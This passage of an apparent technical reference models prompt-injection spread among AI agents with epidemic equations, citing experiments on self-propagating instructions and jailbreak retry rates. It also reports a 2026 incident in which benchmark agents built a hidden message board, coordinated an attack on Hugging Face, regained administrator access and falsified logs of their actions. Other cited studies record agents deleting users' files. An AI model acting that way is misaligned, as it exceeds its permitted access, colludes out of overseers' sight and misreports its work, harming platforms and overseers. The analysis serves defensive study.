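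The other is the even mixing. Perisic and Bauch (2009), in *Social Contact Networks and Disease Eradicability under Voluntary Vaccination*, simulated people who decide whether to vaccinate based on infections among their contacts. When each person had few contacts, those around a case vaccinated quickly and contained the outbreak without compulsion. They also point out that smallpox was eradicated by 1980 even though vaccination was voluntary in many places. An assistant that exchanges files with five colleagues might fit this case if its owner can see that a colleague's assistant is infected, but an agent on a public forum wouldn't.

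A hosted model removes much of the problem, because the vendor makes patching decisions for all its customers. The vendor may still patch too little if customers bear most of the damage.

### Models in which defenders and attackers adapt

Some recent models of ordinary malware build the response into the equations. Lu and Zhu (2025), in *A novel SIR-based computer virus propagation model with Beddington-DeAngelis functional response*, replace the usual rate of new infections, βSI, with

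βSI/(1 + σ1S + σ2I)

where S and I are numbers of computers. The constant σ1 represents defences that are always on, such as firewalls, and σ2 represents those that strengthen as infections rise, such as isolating affected machines. Computers also lose their protection over time, as in SIRS.

Only σ1 affects R0. At the start of an outbreak I is close to zero, so the term with σ2 disappears, just as the patch rate a × i did. With the paper's parameters, raising σ2 from 0 to 2.5 lowers the steady number of infected computers from about 4.0 to 2.7, in a network of at most ten, while R0 stays at about 6.9. These values were calculated for this reference. The paper gives an R0 of about 1.76 for its baseline settings, but its formula doesn't reproduce that value. Lu and Zhu chose the parameters for illustration rather than fitting them to an outbreak, so the useful result is which defences affect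 R0.

Unlike diseases, which evolve without planning, attackers can study a defence and look for gaps. Hossain, Calboreanu and Wilson (2026), in *GTI-mSEMP Framework*, criticise malware models for treating their rates as fixed, and instead let the rates depend on both sides' choices. In their simulated sensor networks, the attacker divides effort, and the defender a limited budget, among three layers of devices. More attacker effort slows recovery and makes protection lapse sooner, while more defender effort does the opposite.

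The two effects multiply. If an attacker's effort halves γ and doubles ω, an R0 of 3 becomes 6 and the critical patch rate, ω(R0 − 1), rises fivefold. If protection initially lasts 30 days, operators would have to patch an unprotected agent within three days on average instead of 15 (calculated for this reference).

In the simulations, a defender who kept adjusting the budget did better than one with a fixed plan, as long as the defender's effort was at least as effective as the attacker's. This is plausible, but the simulations assume that attackers know the defender's allocation and shift to its weak points instantly. They also need a formula for how much each unit of effort changes each rate, which nobody has measured for AI agents. A model with strategic attackers is more realistic than SIRS but harder to use for forecasting.

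### What a better patching term can't repair

Most of the objection can be met by changing the patching term while keeping the epidemic model. Patching that follows infections needs a term that grows with them, such as a × i, scheduled updates need jumps, and agents that never update need a separate group. Plain SIRS with a constant p is wrong in all these cases, sometimes badly. For example, an operator who measured the patch rate during an outbreak and put it into the formula for the critical rate would be wrongly assuming that patching prompted by the infection would continue without it.

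Deliberate patching defeats forecasting because it involves so few decisions. A vaccination rate averages over the decisions of a very large number of parents, so it is fairly steady even though nobody can predict what one family will do. If most agents run on a few hosted models, protection may depend on one team at one company finding a fix, which leaves nothing to average. With infections growing exponentially at a rate of 0.4 per day, one infected agent becomes about 55 if the fix arrives on day 10 and about 3,000 if it arrives on day 20 (calculated for this reference, for a large deployment). Measuring β or γ doesn't narrow that range, because it comes entirely from the date of the fix.

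A modeller can still calculate what happens for each possible date of a fix, which helps in deciding how much a faster response is worth. Some conclusions don't depend on the date. If R0 is 3 and a fix will reach only half of the agents, the infection can keep growing among the rest after the fix arrives.

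## Does each contact carry the same chance of transmission?

A forecast needs the transmission rate β, which is the number of contacts an infected agent makes per day multiplied by q, the chance that one contact infects a susceptible agent. Treating β as a constant assumes that q is the same at every hop, for every susceptible agent, and each time an agent receives the same instruction. Each assumption can fail, because instructions change as agents pass them on, some agents follow them more readily than others, and an agent that ignored an instruction once may well ignore it again.

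### Measuring transmission hop by hop

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied ideas and goals that lead an agent to pass them on to other agents, mostly through ordinary messages. The researchers generated many candidate texts and kept those that spread best, so the transmission rates they report are for unusually infectious examples.

Their first setting was a team of six agents working through a shared list of programming tasks, with 30 turns each. One agent was infected from the start and could only send direct messages. It promoted one of four causes: whale welfare, AI welfare, the supremacy of one country, or the supremacy of AI. At the end, the researchers warned the other agents that their context was about to be wiped and gave them one last turn to write in their memory files. A language model then scored each file from 0 to 3, and only a 3, meaning clear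 advocacy of the cause, counted as an infection. Because this test is strict, an agent can appear resistant when it merely lacks ability. DeepSeek V3.2 never recorded the AI welfare cause in its memory, which the researchers attributed mainly to limited ability.

In these teams, the original agent did much of the spreading itself. When it could reach only one other agent, which then had to infect the rest, few agents adopted the cause.

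The second setting, a chain of brief meetings, measured spread by newly infected agents. In each meeting, two agents took ten turns each, and then the researchers wiped their context, so an instruction could survive only in an agent's files. One of these was a start-up file, which the agent's software adds to its standing instructions at the start of every session. After each meeting, a language model read the files that the clean agent had changed and judged whether they would make that agent spread the instruction next time. The researchers ran the same number of meetings at every hop, divided evenly among the agents infected at the previous hop. The share of meetings that caused an infection therefore estimates q for that hop.

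An instruction spreads through such a network if each agent meets more than 1/q others while infected. This follows from the threshold rule that R0 must exceed 1, because R0 is q multiplied by the number of those meetings.

For instructions to carry out a particular action, such as creating a file or running a program, q depended on where the infected agent had stored the text.

| Infected agent | Share of later attempts | Infection succeeded | Infected agent failed to pass it on | Other agent didn't take it up |
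|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent in the chain | – | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| Later agent, text in start-up file | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Later agent, text in another file | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

An agent has to meet two others for the instruction to spread if the text is in its start-up file, and six if the text is elsewhere. The chance of transmission averages about 50% across all later agents, so testing only the first hop would overestimate q by about a fifth. At two meetings per agent, that test would give an R0 of 1.2 instead of almost exactly 1 (calculations for this reference).

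The two kinds of later agent differ mostly in how often they pass the instruction on. An agent that had stored the text outside the start-up file usually began its next session without seeing it, and never brought it up. When agents did pass the instruction on, the other agent took it up in about 71% of cases if the sender had it in the start-up file and 55% if it was elsewhere (again calculated for this reference). A modeller could account for these differences by splitting infected agents into two groups, as in a next-generation matrix.

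### Instructions that change on the way

Papadopoulos and colleagues also sent the four kinds of ideological message through chains of up to ten hops. In these chains, they counted an agent as infected if its files held anything it was likely to pass on, even if the original ideology had disappeared. They tested for the ideology separately by asking infected agents questions designed to bring it out.

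For some texts, the infection rate held steady from hop to hop while the cause they promoted faded. A message about AI rights lost its position on rights and became a general invitation to take other minds seriously. One about American dominance became a message about the hardware and operating system that the agents ran on. Agents paraphrased the messages, usually in a milder form, and blended them with the helpful default instructions in their start-up files.

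As in *Agent Smith*, somebody who counted only the visible effects would see the outbreak shrinking while the number of carriers grew.

In the AgentWorm trials, by contrast, rewording reduced infection to 74% per hop, compared with at least 86% for fixed files. *AgentWorm* reports that the reworded requests became vaguer and sounded less authoritative. The two results may differ because the papers counted infections differently. An AgentWorm infection required the agent to save a particular instruction and carry out a particular task, so a vague copy was likely to fail. In the ten-hop chains of *Mind Viruses*, a vague copy counted as an infection if it was likely to spread further. The action instructions in *Mind Viruses*, which agents mostly copied word for word, also kept a nearly constant infection rate after a small drop at the second hop.

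A forecast depends heavily on whether q stays steady or falls with each hop, and a short test may not show which. Suppose every infected agent meets two others. If q is always 74%, one infected agent leads to about 7 new infections at the fifth hop and 50 at the tenth. If q instead starts at 98% and falls by 14% of its value at each hop, its average over five hops is the same, but it leads to about 6 new infections at the fifth hop and only one at the tenth (calculated for this reference). AgentWorm's chains stopped at five hops, and the paper gives a single average for each route.

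Changes can also make an instruction more infectious. Papadopoulos and colleagues ran their four action instructions through 20 hops, deleting everything but the start-up file between meetings. All four survived, two mostly unchanged and two with accumulated changes. When the researchers tested each surviving version in 50 new meetings, some versions of the two changed instructions infected more agents than the original had. With 50 meetings, a rate near one half is uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way, and the best of several versions will look good partly by luck. Still, versions that spread better should become more common through natural selection, because they leave more copies. A version that is 20% more infectious than its rivals and starts with 1% of infections would account for half of them after about 25 hops, as long as susceptible agents remain plentiful (the 14-point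 and 25-hop figures were calculated for this report). A β measured at the start of a long outbreak could therefore be too low for its later stages.

### Agents that differ

In the chain, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune to the action instructions. It refused the one in its own start-up file, deleted it and warned the agent it was meeting. Gemini 3.1 Pro also resisted strongly, though less so when its start-up file was empty. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, so general capability is a poor guide to resistance. The comparison probably understates GPT-5.4's susceptibility relative to Haiku's somewhat, because the researchers had developed the texts against Haiku.

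Harmful content usually spread less well. In the coding teams, the AI supremacy message infected DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 or Haiku 4.5. In the chain, no harmful ideology spread among Haiku agents, but an instruction to delete files from a user's home directory did. The Hacker News' *AI "Mind Viruses" Can Spread Between Agents Through Persistent Prompt Files* (2026) describes an episode in which Haiku agents deleted credentials and a software project. Susceptibility therefore depends on both the model and the instruction, so a company can't measure it once for each model and reuse the figure for the next attack.

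The chance of transmission also depends on an agent's start-up file, its task and what it is told about its setting. Agents with an empty start-up file were the most susceptible, and a short warning in that file cut infection to almost zero. Agents with programming tasks spread the instruction less, mainly because carriers focused on their project files and did not mention it. When the researchers told agents they were on a social network, the agents trusted messages less and the infection rate fell considerably.

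The chance of transmission fell further when the instruction had to travel through posts on a simulated social network. The researchers found texts that infected a first agent, but that agent's posts diluted the instruction so much, and appeared among so many others, that no second agent caught it. A version that relied partly on conventional malware spread one hop about 60% of the time with Gemini 3 Flash and about 5% with GPT-5.4, but didn't work on Haiku.

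Transmission rates also don't carry over well from one setting to another. Of the six texts developed in the coding teams, two infected no agents in the chain, one had difficulty spreading beyond a few hops, and three spread through all ten hops.

Some of the variation in published rates comes from how studies judge success. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) scored the same kind of jailbreak in two ways. It succeeded in 96.0% of cases when any response without common refusal phrases counted as a success, but in 2.7% when a language model judged whether the answer was specific and convincing. Many responses neither refused the request nor answered it. AgentWorm's checks for files on disk are less prone to this problem than the judge model in *Mind Viruses*.

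Even with a perfect judge, an average success rate can hide large differences between routes and tasks. In the AgentWorm trials, attacks on GLM-5 succeeded 56% of the time overall, but 90% of the time through add-on packages and 39% through each of the other two routes. Across the nine combinations of route and task, the rate ranged from 16% to 92%. It also varies widely between models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 272,000 attempts by 464 people in a public competition. The success rate was 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

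Variation in susceptibility can change the size of an outbreak without changing the threshold. For example, an SIS infection with an R0 of 3 settles at 67% of agents infected if all agents are alike. If half the agents are immune and the other half are twice as susceptible, R0 is still 3, but the infection settles at 33%.

The threshold moves if the agents that catch the instruction most easily also pass it on most often. Suppose half the agents catch it and pass it on at twice the average rate, and the other half do neither. R0 is then twice the value calculated from the average rates (calculated for this report). An assistant that follows strangers' instructions and messages everyone would fit this pattern, while a busy coding agent that accepts an instruction but forgets it before passing it on would not.

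### Repeated exposures

If every attempt on an agent succeeds with chance q, independently of earlier attempts, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

This is the formula used earlier for mutations, and AgentWorm's retries can be used to test it. The column for independent attempts was calculated for this reference.

| Model | First attempt | Three independent attempts would give | Observed within three attempts |
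|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 62% | 95% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 90% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 48% | 86% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 46% | 84% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 22% | 53% | 40% |

All five models fall short of the formula. Part of the reason is how the trials worked. The infected agent tried again only if its target had not saved the instruction. If the target saved it and later refused the harmful task, the trial failed with no second chance. Looking only at whether the target saved the instruction removes most of the gap for two models. Independent attempts would have led to about 98% of Minimax agents and 95% of DeepSeek agents saving it, and the observed shares were 96% and 92%. For Kimi, the figures are 73% and 65%. But for GLM-5 and Nemotron, independence would give about 90%, and only 64% and 66% saved it. (The expected shares are estimates for this reference, and assume that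 agents which saved the instruction were equally likely to complete the other steps whichever attempt had succeeded.)

With GLM-5 and Nemotron, some trials were much harder than others and stayed that way. GLM-5's results are consistent with 44% of trials never succeeding and the rest succeeding 86% of the time on each attempt. This gives a success rate of 48% on the first attempt and 56% within three, as observed. It would still give 56% within ten attempts, whereas the independence formula predicts more than 99%. The first-attempt average is the same in both cases, so it is a poor basis for predicting the success rate over repeated attempts.

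The differences in GLM-5's rates between routes explain some of this, but probably not all. Even if every successful attack through an add-on package had worked at the first attempt, the other two routes would have needed a first-attempt rate of 27% for the average to reach 48%. Three independent attempts at that rate would have succeeded well over half the time, rather than 39% of the time (also calculated for this reference). A target's first refusal may have made it more likely to refuse again, or some conversations may have been harder for the attacker from the start.

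Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found the same effect of averaging in data on repeated jailbreak attempts, which covered 159 harmful requests to several leading models. For any single request, the results followed the independence formula, so the chance that every attempt failed fell exponentially with the number of attempts. The average of this chance over all requests fell much more slowly, because a few requests had extremely low success rates and kept failing after the easy ones had succeeded.

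For example, if q varies between cases and is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, the average chance that n attempts all fail is 1/(n + 1). A single attempt fails half the time, as it would if q were 50% in every case. But seven attempts all fail in one case in eight, compared with one in 128 if q were always 50%.

Newer models show the same shortfall in prompt-injection tests. In the figures below, those for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for Opus 4.6 without additional safeguards come from VentureBeat, and the rest come from Schneier (2026), *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. The last column was calculated for this reference.

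| Model | Success on one attempt | Number of attempts | Observed success | Success if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | almost 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |

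This means that 15 messages to one agent cause fewer infections on average than one message to each of 15 agents. At GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, the 15 agents would have about 0.47 infections in total on average, while the single agent would have a 20% chance of infection (calculated for this reference, treating the test cases as if they were different agents). An epidemic model that multiplies the number of messages by q will therefore overestimate spread in a small team whose members write to each other all day, and counting different recipients is safer.

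Repetition can also have the opposite effect, if agents adopt an idea only after hearing it from several others. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes simple contagion, in which one contact is enough, from complex contagion, which needs reinforcement from several contacts. It cites earlier work in which language-model agents tended to change their beliefs only once enough of their neighbours disagreed with them.

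The SIR family assumes simple contagion. If an agent needs contact with two infected agents at about the same time, new infections are proportional to i² instead of i, and an SIS model becomes

di/dt = bi²(1 − i) − γi

where b is a constant. When i is very small, i² is far smaller still, so cleanup always wins and a single infected agent can't start an outbreak. With b/γ equal to 6, an infection that starts below about 21% of agents dies out, and one that starts above that level settles at about 79% (calculated for this reference). R0 is then useless as a threshold, because what matters is how many agents the attacker infects at the start. AgentWorm's targets caught the instruction from one infected agent, so simple contagion is the better assumption there. Complex contagion may suit ideological messages in a team, where several infected colleagues can repeat the same message.

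### Copies of one model

The independence formula also fails when many agents run the same model. If a text infects one copy, it will probably infect many of the others, so their infections are not independent.

Suppose 1,000 agents receive an instruction, and each has a 10% chance of following it. If they respond independently, about 100 will follow it, and the number will almost always be between 70 and 130. Now suppose the agents belong to ten model families with 100 copies each. Each family has a 10% chance of being susceptible, and all its copies respond alike. The average is still 100 agents, but the number varies much more (the table was calculated for this reference).

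| 1,000 agents | Nobody follows the instruction | At least 200 follow it | At least 400 follow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | practically never | practically never | practically never |
| Ten families | 35% | 26% | 1% |
| Five families | 59% | 41% | 8% |
| One model | 90% | 10% | 10% |

With a single model, either nobody follows the instruction or all 1,000 agents do. The average of 100 never occurs.

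This also affects whether R0 exceeds the epidemic threshold of 1. If each infected agent contacts eight others at random, the average chance of transmission gives an R0 of 0.8, and a modeller would expect every outbreak to die out. If the agents are split among ten model families, there is a 26% chance that at least two families are susceptible, which makes R0 at least 1.6. If all the agents run one model, R0 is 8 if that model is susceptible and zero if it isn't.

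In practice, copies don't all respond identically, because their tasks, files and conversations differ and the models' output is partly random. In *Mind Viruses*, even a successful action instruction infected only about half the agents it reached. Suppose each of the ten families has a 20% chance of being susceptible, and half the copies in a susceptible family follow the instruction. The average is still 100 agents, but the chance that nobody follows the instruction drops from 35% to 11%. That is still far above the chance if agents responded independently (calculated for this reference).

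The families may not be independent of each other either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer on ordinary test questions, especially if they have the same developer or architecture, and that more accurate models share more of their errors. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on several model families, although they also released 95 successful attacks on Qwen that worked on none of the closed models. Ten families might therefore behave more like five, which would make both a complete failure of the attack and a very large outbreak more likely.

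An operator can narrow the range by testing the instruction on a few copies of each model, since the first few results are a good guide to much of what the other copies will do. But the test requires the text of the instruction, and *Mind Viruses* suggests that the results could be different for the next instruction.

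## Can the network of contacts be known?

The other factor in β is the number of contacts an infected agent makes. Researchers chose that number themselves in most experiments so far, so it is the part of a forecast with the least evidence.

A contact happens when one agent reads something that another agent wrote. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* distinguishes possible contacts, where an agent's tools let it reach another's output, from actual ones, where it takes that output into its context. Tencent's audit of deployments looked for possible contacts. These can far outnumber actual ones. For example, a company wiki connects every assistant that can open it, but most pages have few readers.

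The order of events matters too. If Bob's assistant reads Alice's report on Monday and Alice's assistant picks up a malicious instruction on Tuesday, that report can't have carried the instruction to Bob's assistant. A map that records only that Bob's assistant reads Alice's reports would still count this as a route. *Share-Borne AI Virus* avoids this problem in its simulated offices by recording the order of every read and write and treating each version of a file separately.

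### Who reads whom

Agents can come into contact in several ways. In one common arrangement, an agent called an orchestrator splits up a task and hands the parts to other agents, called sub-agents.

| Structure | Who reads what | Hubs |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise email | The recipient reads each message | Only agents with many correspondents, such as customer support |
| Group channel | Every member can read every post | No single agent, because all members are equally connected |
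| Orchestrator with sub-agents | Sub-agents read the orchestrator's instructions, and it reads their results | The orchestrator |
| Shared memory | Any agent whose search retrieves an entry | The store itself |
| Shared code | Every agent that works on the code or runs it | Widely used files and packages |
| Add-on marketplace | Agents that install an add-on read what its publisher wrote | Popular add-ons |

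A group of agents without a hub can be more dangerous than one with a hub. By the eigenvalue rule, ten agents that all read one another in a channel have a λ of 9, while an orchestrator with nine sub-agents has a λ of only 3 (calculated for this reference). An instruction would therefore need to spread three times as easily over each link to persist in the orchestrator's group as in the channel. But an operator can patch the orchestrator, and no agent in the channel has an equivalent role.

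Most links in a marketplace run one way, as in the earlier newsletter example. Agents that install an infected add-on can't infect others through the marketplace unless they can publish or change add-ons. They could still spread the infection by recommending the add-on to other agents in a chat channel.

Spread also depends on the links between groups. *Targeted Quarantine Strategies Mitigate SIS-model Cyber Epidemics on Complex Networks* (2026) describes networks divided into communities, where an infection may stay in one community for some time and then reach the next through a single bridging machine. An assistant that belongs to two departments' channels could be such a bridge.

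### Stored material as a contaminated water supply

Email, files, shared memory and code persist, so a malicious prompt stored in them can infect agents long after the agent that wrote it has recovered, just as a contaminated well can make people ill after the person who contaminated it has recovered. SIR-type models leave out this route, because in them only infected agents infect others.

To add it, let w be the number of infected items in use per agent. Then

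di/dt = βsi + β_w·s·w − γi

dw/dt = ξi − δw

Here ξ is the number of infected items an infected agent writes per day, and δ is the rate at which items are deleted or fall out of use. The new transmission rate, β_w, is the number of agents that one infected item infects per day when all agents are susceptible.

An infected agent infects β/γ others directly. It also writes ξ/γ infected items before somebody cleans it, and each item infects β_w agents a day for 1/δ days. Adding the two routes gives

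R0 = β/γ + β_w·ξ/(γδ)

Suppose β is 0.1, γ is 0.2, ξ is 0.4, β_w is 0.03 and δ is 0.01, all per day. Direct contact alone gives an R0 of 0.5, which looks safe, but stored items add 6. The table has the total for different cleanup efforts. (The rates in this example are invented, and the results were calculated for this reference.)

| | Items stay in use for 100 days | Items stay in use for 10 days |
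|---|---|---|
| Agents cleaned after 5 days on average | 6.5 | 1.1 |
| Agents cleaned after 1 day on average | 1.3 | 0.22 |

Neither cleaning agents five times as fast nor clearing the store ten times as fast is enough to end the infection, but doing both ends it easily.

A single mass cleanup of the agents fails more visibly. If cleaned agents gain no protection, the share of infected agents in the first case settles at 85%, with about 34 infected items in use per agent. If the operator then cleaned every agent at once but not the items, about 60% of agents would be infected again a day later.

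The store also makes the outbreak look less serious than it is, because it spreads the infection slowly. In the first case infections double about every 11 days, but with the same R0 of 6.5 and only direct contact, they would double every 15 hours. An operator who didn't know about the store and estimated R0 from the growth rate would get about 1.3 and badly underestimate the effort needed to stop the outbreak.

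*Share-Borne AI Virus* has the best evidence that stored items matter this much. The long-lived file in the DeepSeek-V4-Pro run mentioned earlier accounts for 22 of the run's 30 infections, counting the 14 assistants it infected directly and the infections they passed on. Some chains of infection stalled for more than 20 steps and then resumed because the files were still in circulation. The researchers conclude that resetting an assistant's memory doesn't end an outbreak, since the next infected file can reinfect the assistant.

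Contacts also limited the spread in these simulations more than susceptibility did. When a clean assistant read an infected file, it took up the attacker's goal 69% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. But when a clean assistant read a file, the file was infected only 18% to 55% of the time.

The reservoir model treats all infected items alike, which is wrong here. Most files had few readers, and the three assistants that infected the most others were each the most widely read in their run. An operator could therefore remove much of the risk with modest effort by screening the most widely shared files first.

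### Experiments that vary the structure

Several research groups have run the same kind of attack on teams of agents connected in different ways. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) measured the spread of false claims, which may not spread like injected instructions. Without a defence, R0 was 0.86 when the agents formed a ring and 1.21 in a scale-free network, where a few agents have most of the links. Changing the structure alone was therefore enough to raise R0 above the epidemic threshold of 1. The paper's defence, which adjusts how agents interact as false claims spread, kept R0 below 1 in every structure and made more difference than the structure did.

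The differences are harder to see in small teams. *From Spark to Fire* planted an instruction in one member of a team of four. The final rate of spread was 100% in a chain built with MetaGPT and in stars built with LangGraph and CrewAI, and 89% in a chain built with LangChain. Structure could make little difference with only three other agents to reach, and each team also ran on different software. In the CrewAI team, the reviewer took instructions from a manager and never read the other workers' raw messages, but the error still spread, presumably because the manager passed it on.

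*BlindGuard* (2025) compared structures over three rounds of conversation. With TAM, one of the defences it tested, the attack success rates after the third round were as follows.

| | Chain | Tree | Star |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set of tests | 27.3% | 26.0% | 28.7% |
| Second set | 23.7% | 22.0% | 28.3% |
| Third set | 8.8% | 8.1% | 8.1% |

The star was the worst structure in two of the three sets, by about one to six percentage points. This effect is much smaller than the theory of hubs might suggest, although three rounds give a hub little time to reinfect the others. Prompt injections were also harder to contain in sparse structures. The defences look for agents whose behaviour differs from their neighbours', so they have less evidence when an agent has few neighbours.

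The attacker's aim also affects which structure is safest. In *Don't Trust Your Upstream* (2025), an attack enters through agents that read outside material and succeeds only if it has the intended effect several hops downstream. In the chain of seven agents, it has to make six hops. If each hop works 74% of the time, as AgentWorm's direct messages did, the attack completes all six about 16% of the time. In a star it needs only two hops, from the entry agent to the hub and from the hub to the target, and succeeds 55% of the time (calculated for this reference). A chain therefore protects a single sensitive agent much better than a star, even if the share of infected agents ends up similar.

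Cutting links can disrupt useful work. *BlindGuard* once flagged a harmless agent at the centre of a star network as malicious, and blocking that agent's outgoing messages stopped it from redistributing anything, including useful work. According to *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, an earlier study, *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, found that defences which reduce the spread of malicious instructions can impair collaboration. None of these experiments measures how much work is lost for a given gain in safety, which an operator would need to know to choose a structure.

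### The message board of July 2026

In all these experiments, the researchers decided whose output each agent could read. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI made contacts that nobody had planned. OpenAI was testing their hacking skills on a benchmark named ExploitGym and meant to keep them isolated from one another. But they all installed software from the same package repository, and some began leaving messages in it.

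METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the resulting message board and sent over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, did the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research.

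Nobody had planted a prompt injection. The agents started the board themselves, mostly because they had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the benchmark was scored. The incident is therefore evidence about contacts but not about how often injections succeed. The figure of 700 out of 1,200 should not be used as a transmission rate, because about 95% of the agents involved were copies of one model, and they shared a motive that an ordinary email assistant wouldn't have. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also describes some agents that read the board and refused to take part.

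A forecaster who used the intended contact network would have wrongly put R0 at zero. Assuming instead that every agent able to reach the repository would read the board would have made the estimate too high, since OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and only about 1,200 took part.

The board's growth doesn't follow a simple epidemic curve either. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted, and after six hours 76 had. The doubling time was about half an hour over the first three hours and almost six hours over the next three (calculated for this reference). Numbers rose again on 10 and 11 July, partly because OpenAI launched more agents. Anyone who fitted an SIR model to the total would mistake the growth from those launches for contagion.

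The board's hubs were the shared store and a few agents that acted as coordinators. METR estimates that one coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and in a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with it. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all of the attack's most important coordinators, and activity dropped sharply. The drop can't be attributed to the loss of hubs alone, because so many ordinary agents stopped too. The next day another agent was coordinating much of the remaining work.

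The shared store mattered more, and it behaved like the reservoir in the epidemic model. On 19 July, agents running a different AI model found material that earlier agents had left in the repository and used it to regain administrator access. On 20 July, responders disabled 311 repositories used for the message board, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

Emptying the store had not been enough before. Agents had built an earlier board in May, and OpenAI erased it in early July when it rebuilt the repository after an outage. By 8 July agents had started a new one by a different method. OpenAI notes that it had trained the model while the first board existed, so the model may have learned to look for such channels. If so, part of the reservoir was in the model itself, and cleaning files could not remove it.

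### What logs could reveal

The incident is close to a best case for reconstructing contacts, because one company ran the agents, the model and the repository. METR received the contents of the board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and could trace messages to the agents that wrote and read them. From a random sample of 100 messages, METR concluded that the agents in its transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

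Even so, the records had gaps. Agents also communicated through other parts of the repository and through outside services. Most transcripts were missing a small part of the agent's activity. In about 7% of transcripts, agents had falsified the record of some of their own actions, although METR found only small tests of such falsification. The transcripts had no exact times for individual actions, so METR had to reconstruct them. Without reliable times, investigators can't tell from a contact map who infected whom. They had to leave most of the reading to AI agents, which made errors, and the investigation used about $400,000 of computing credits in six days.

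The logs existed, but nobody recognised the network in time. On 27 June, responders linked a security alert to agents using the repository as an improvised message board, and advised that OpenAI didn't need to stop the test. The leaders who handled the outage a week later didn't realise that the board existed or why it mattered. OpenAI has since estimated that its current software for monitoring models' reasoning would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

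In ordinary use, several organisations each hold only part of the relevant records. An email provider can see that a message arrived, but often not whether an assistant read it. A marketplace can count downloads of an add-on. The company that hosts the model processes the text that agents read, but may not know which agents belong to the same office or where a piece of text came from. If an agent runs on its owner's computer with a local model, the owner may have the only record. Combining these records would mean sharing private correspondence.

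The simulated offices and households in *Share-Borne AI Virus* suggest that an average number of contacts would not be a good substitute for a full map, because who reads which file seems to matter more than the total number of files received. Assistants received an average of 1.2 files from other assistants in the least busy scenarios and 4.6 in the busiest. The share of assistants infected varied little with the level of activity, but it varied a lot between individual scenarios. Busier scenarios also had more assistants to infect, which may hide some of the effect of activity.

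Missing links matter most when they are the only connection between two groups of agents. If two departments share a single assistant, a log that records 95% of contacts could still omit the one that lets an infection pass between them. Logs are also least likely to cover unplanned contacts, because operators record the channels they know about.

### Links that form in response to the infection

Even a complete map of the network can go out of date during an outbreak. People often avoid those who are ill, and operators may likewise disconnect agents when infections rise. Suppose R0 is 3, cleanup gives no protection against reinfection, and each infected agent's contacts shrink in proportion to the infected share, so that they fall by 40% when 40% of agents are infected. The endemic level is then 42%, compared with 67% if contacts stay fixed (calculated for this reference). As with patching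 that responds to infections, the epidemic threshold stays the same.

On the message board the opposite happened. Agents that had joined created mailboxes, tools for sharing files and new assignments, and some recruited others for risky experiments. If infected agents create contacts in this way, β rises with i, and an SIS model becomes

di/dt = β(1 + ci)i(1 − i) − γi

where c is the strength of the effect. As with complex contagion, the outcome then depends on how many agents are infected at the start. With β/γ equal to 0.8 and c equal to 4, an infection that starts below about 10% of agents dies out, but one that starts above that settles at about 65% (calculated for this reference). An operator who had measured every contact correctly before the outbreak would find an R0 of 0.8 and wrongly rule out the second outcome.

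Contacts can't keep rising in proportion to the number of infected agents, because each message gets a smaller share of its readers' attention as a channel fills up. After about a day, the board's main list of messages had become so long that agents found it awkward to read, which is one reason they set up mailboxes.

New links may also be partly predictable from whether agents are stuck on their tasks. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among the 198, out of 898 in the benchmark, that none of its models had ever solved. A forecaster who knew which agents were stuck would have had a better idea of where new contacts would form than one with only the network diagram.

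## How long does a patch protect?

Even if researchers could measure both factors of β, an SIRS forecast would still need the waning rate ω. In people, immunity can wane because antibodies decline after a vaccination. But a patched model that nobody changes should respond to the same text in the same context next year much as it does today. An agent's protection ends only when something changes, such as the attack, the model or the agent's settings, and the form of waning depends on which of these changes.

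### Five ways to lose protection

In the SIRS model, every protected agent has the same small chance of losing its protection each day, independently of the others, but only some of the real causes of lost protection work that way.

| Cause | How protection is lost | Does a constant ω fit? |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker finds a variant that the patch doesn't stop | Suddenly, for every agent with that patch | No |
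| A model update or fine-tuning undoes the defence | Suddenly for all agents on a hosted model, one by one for self-hosted agents, and often only in part | Only if many operators update independently |
| New, unpatched agents replace old ones | By turnover, as the protected share shrinks | Yes, if replacements are spread evenly over time |
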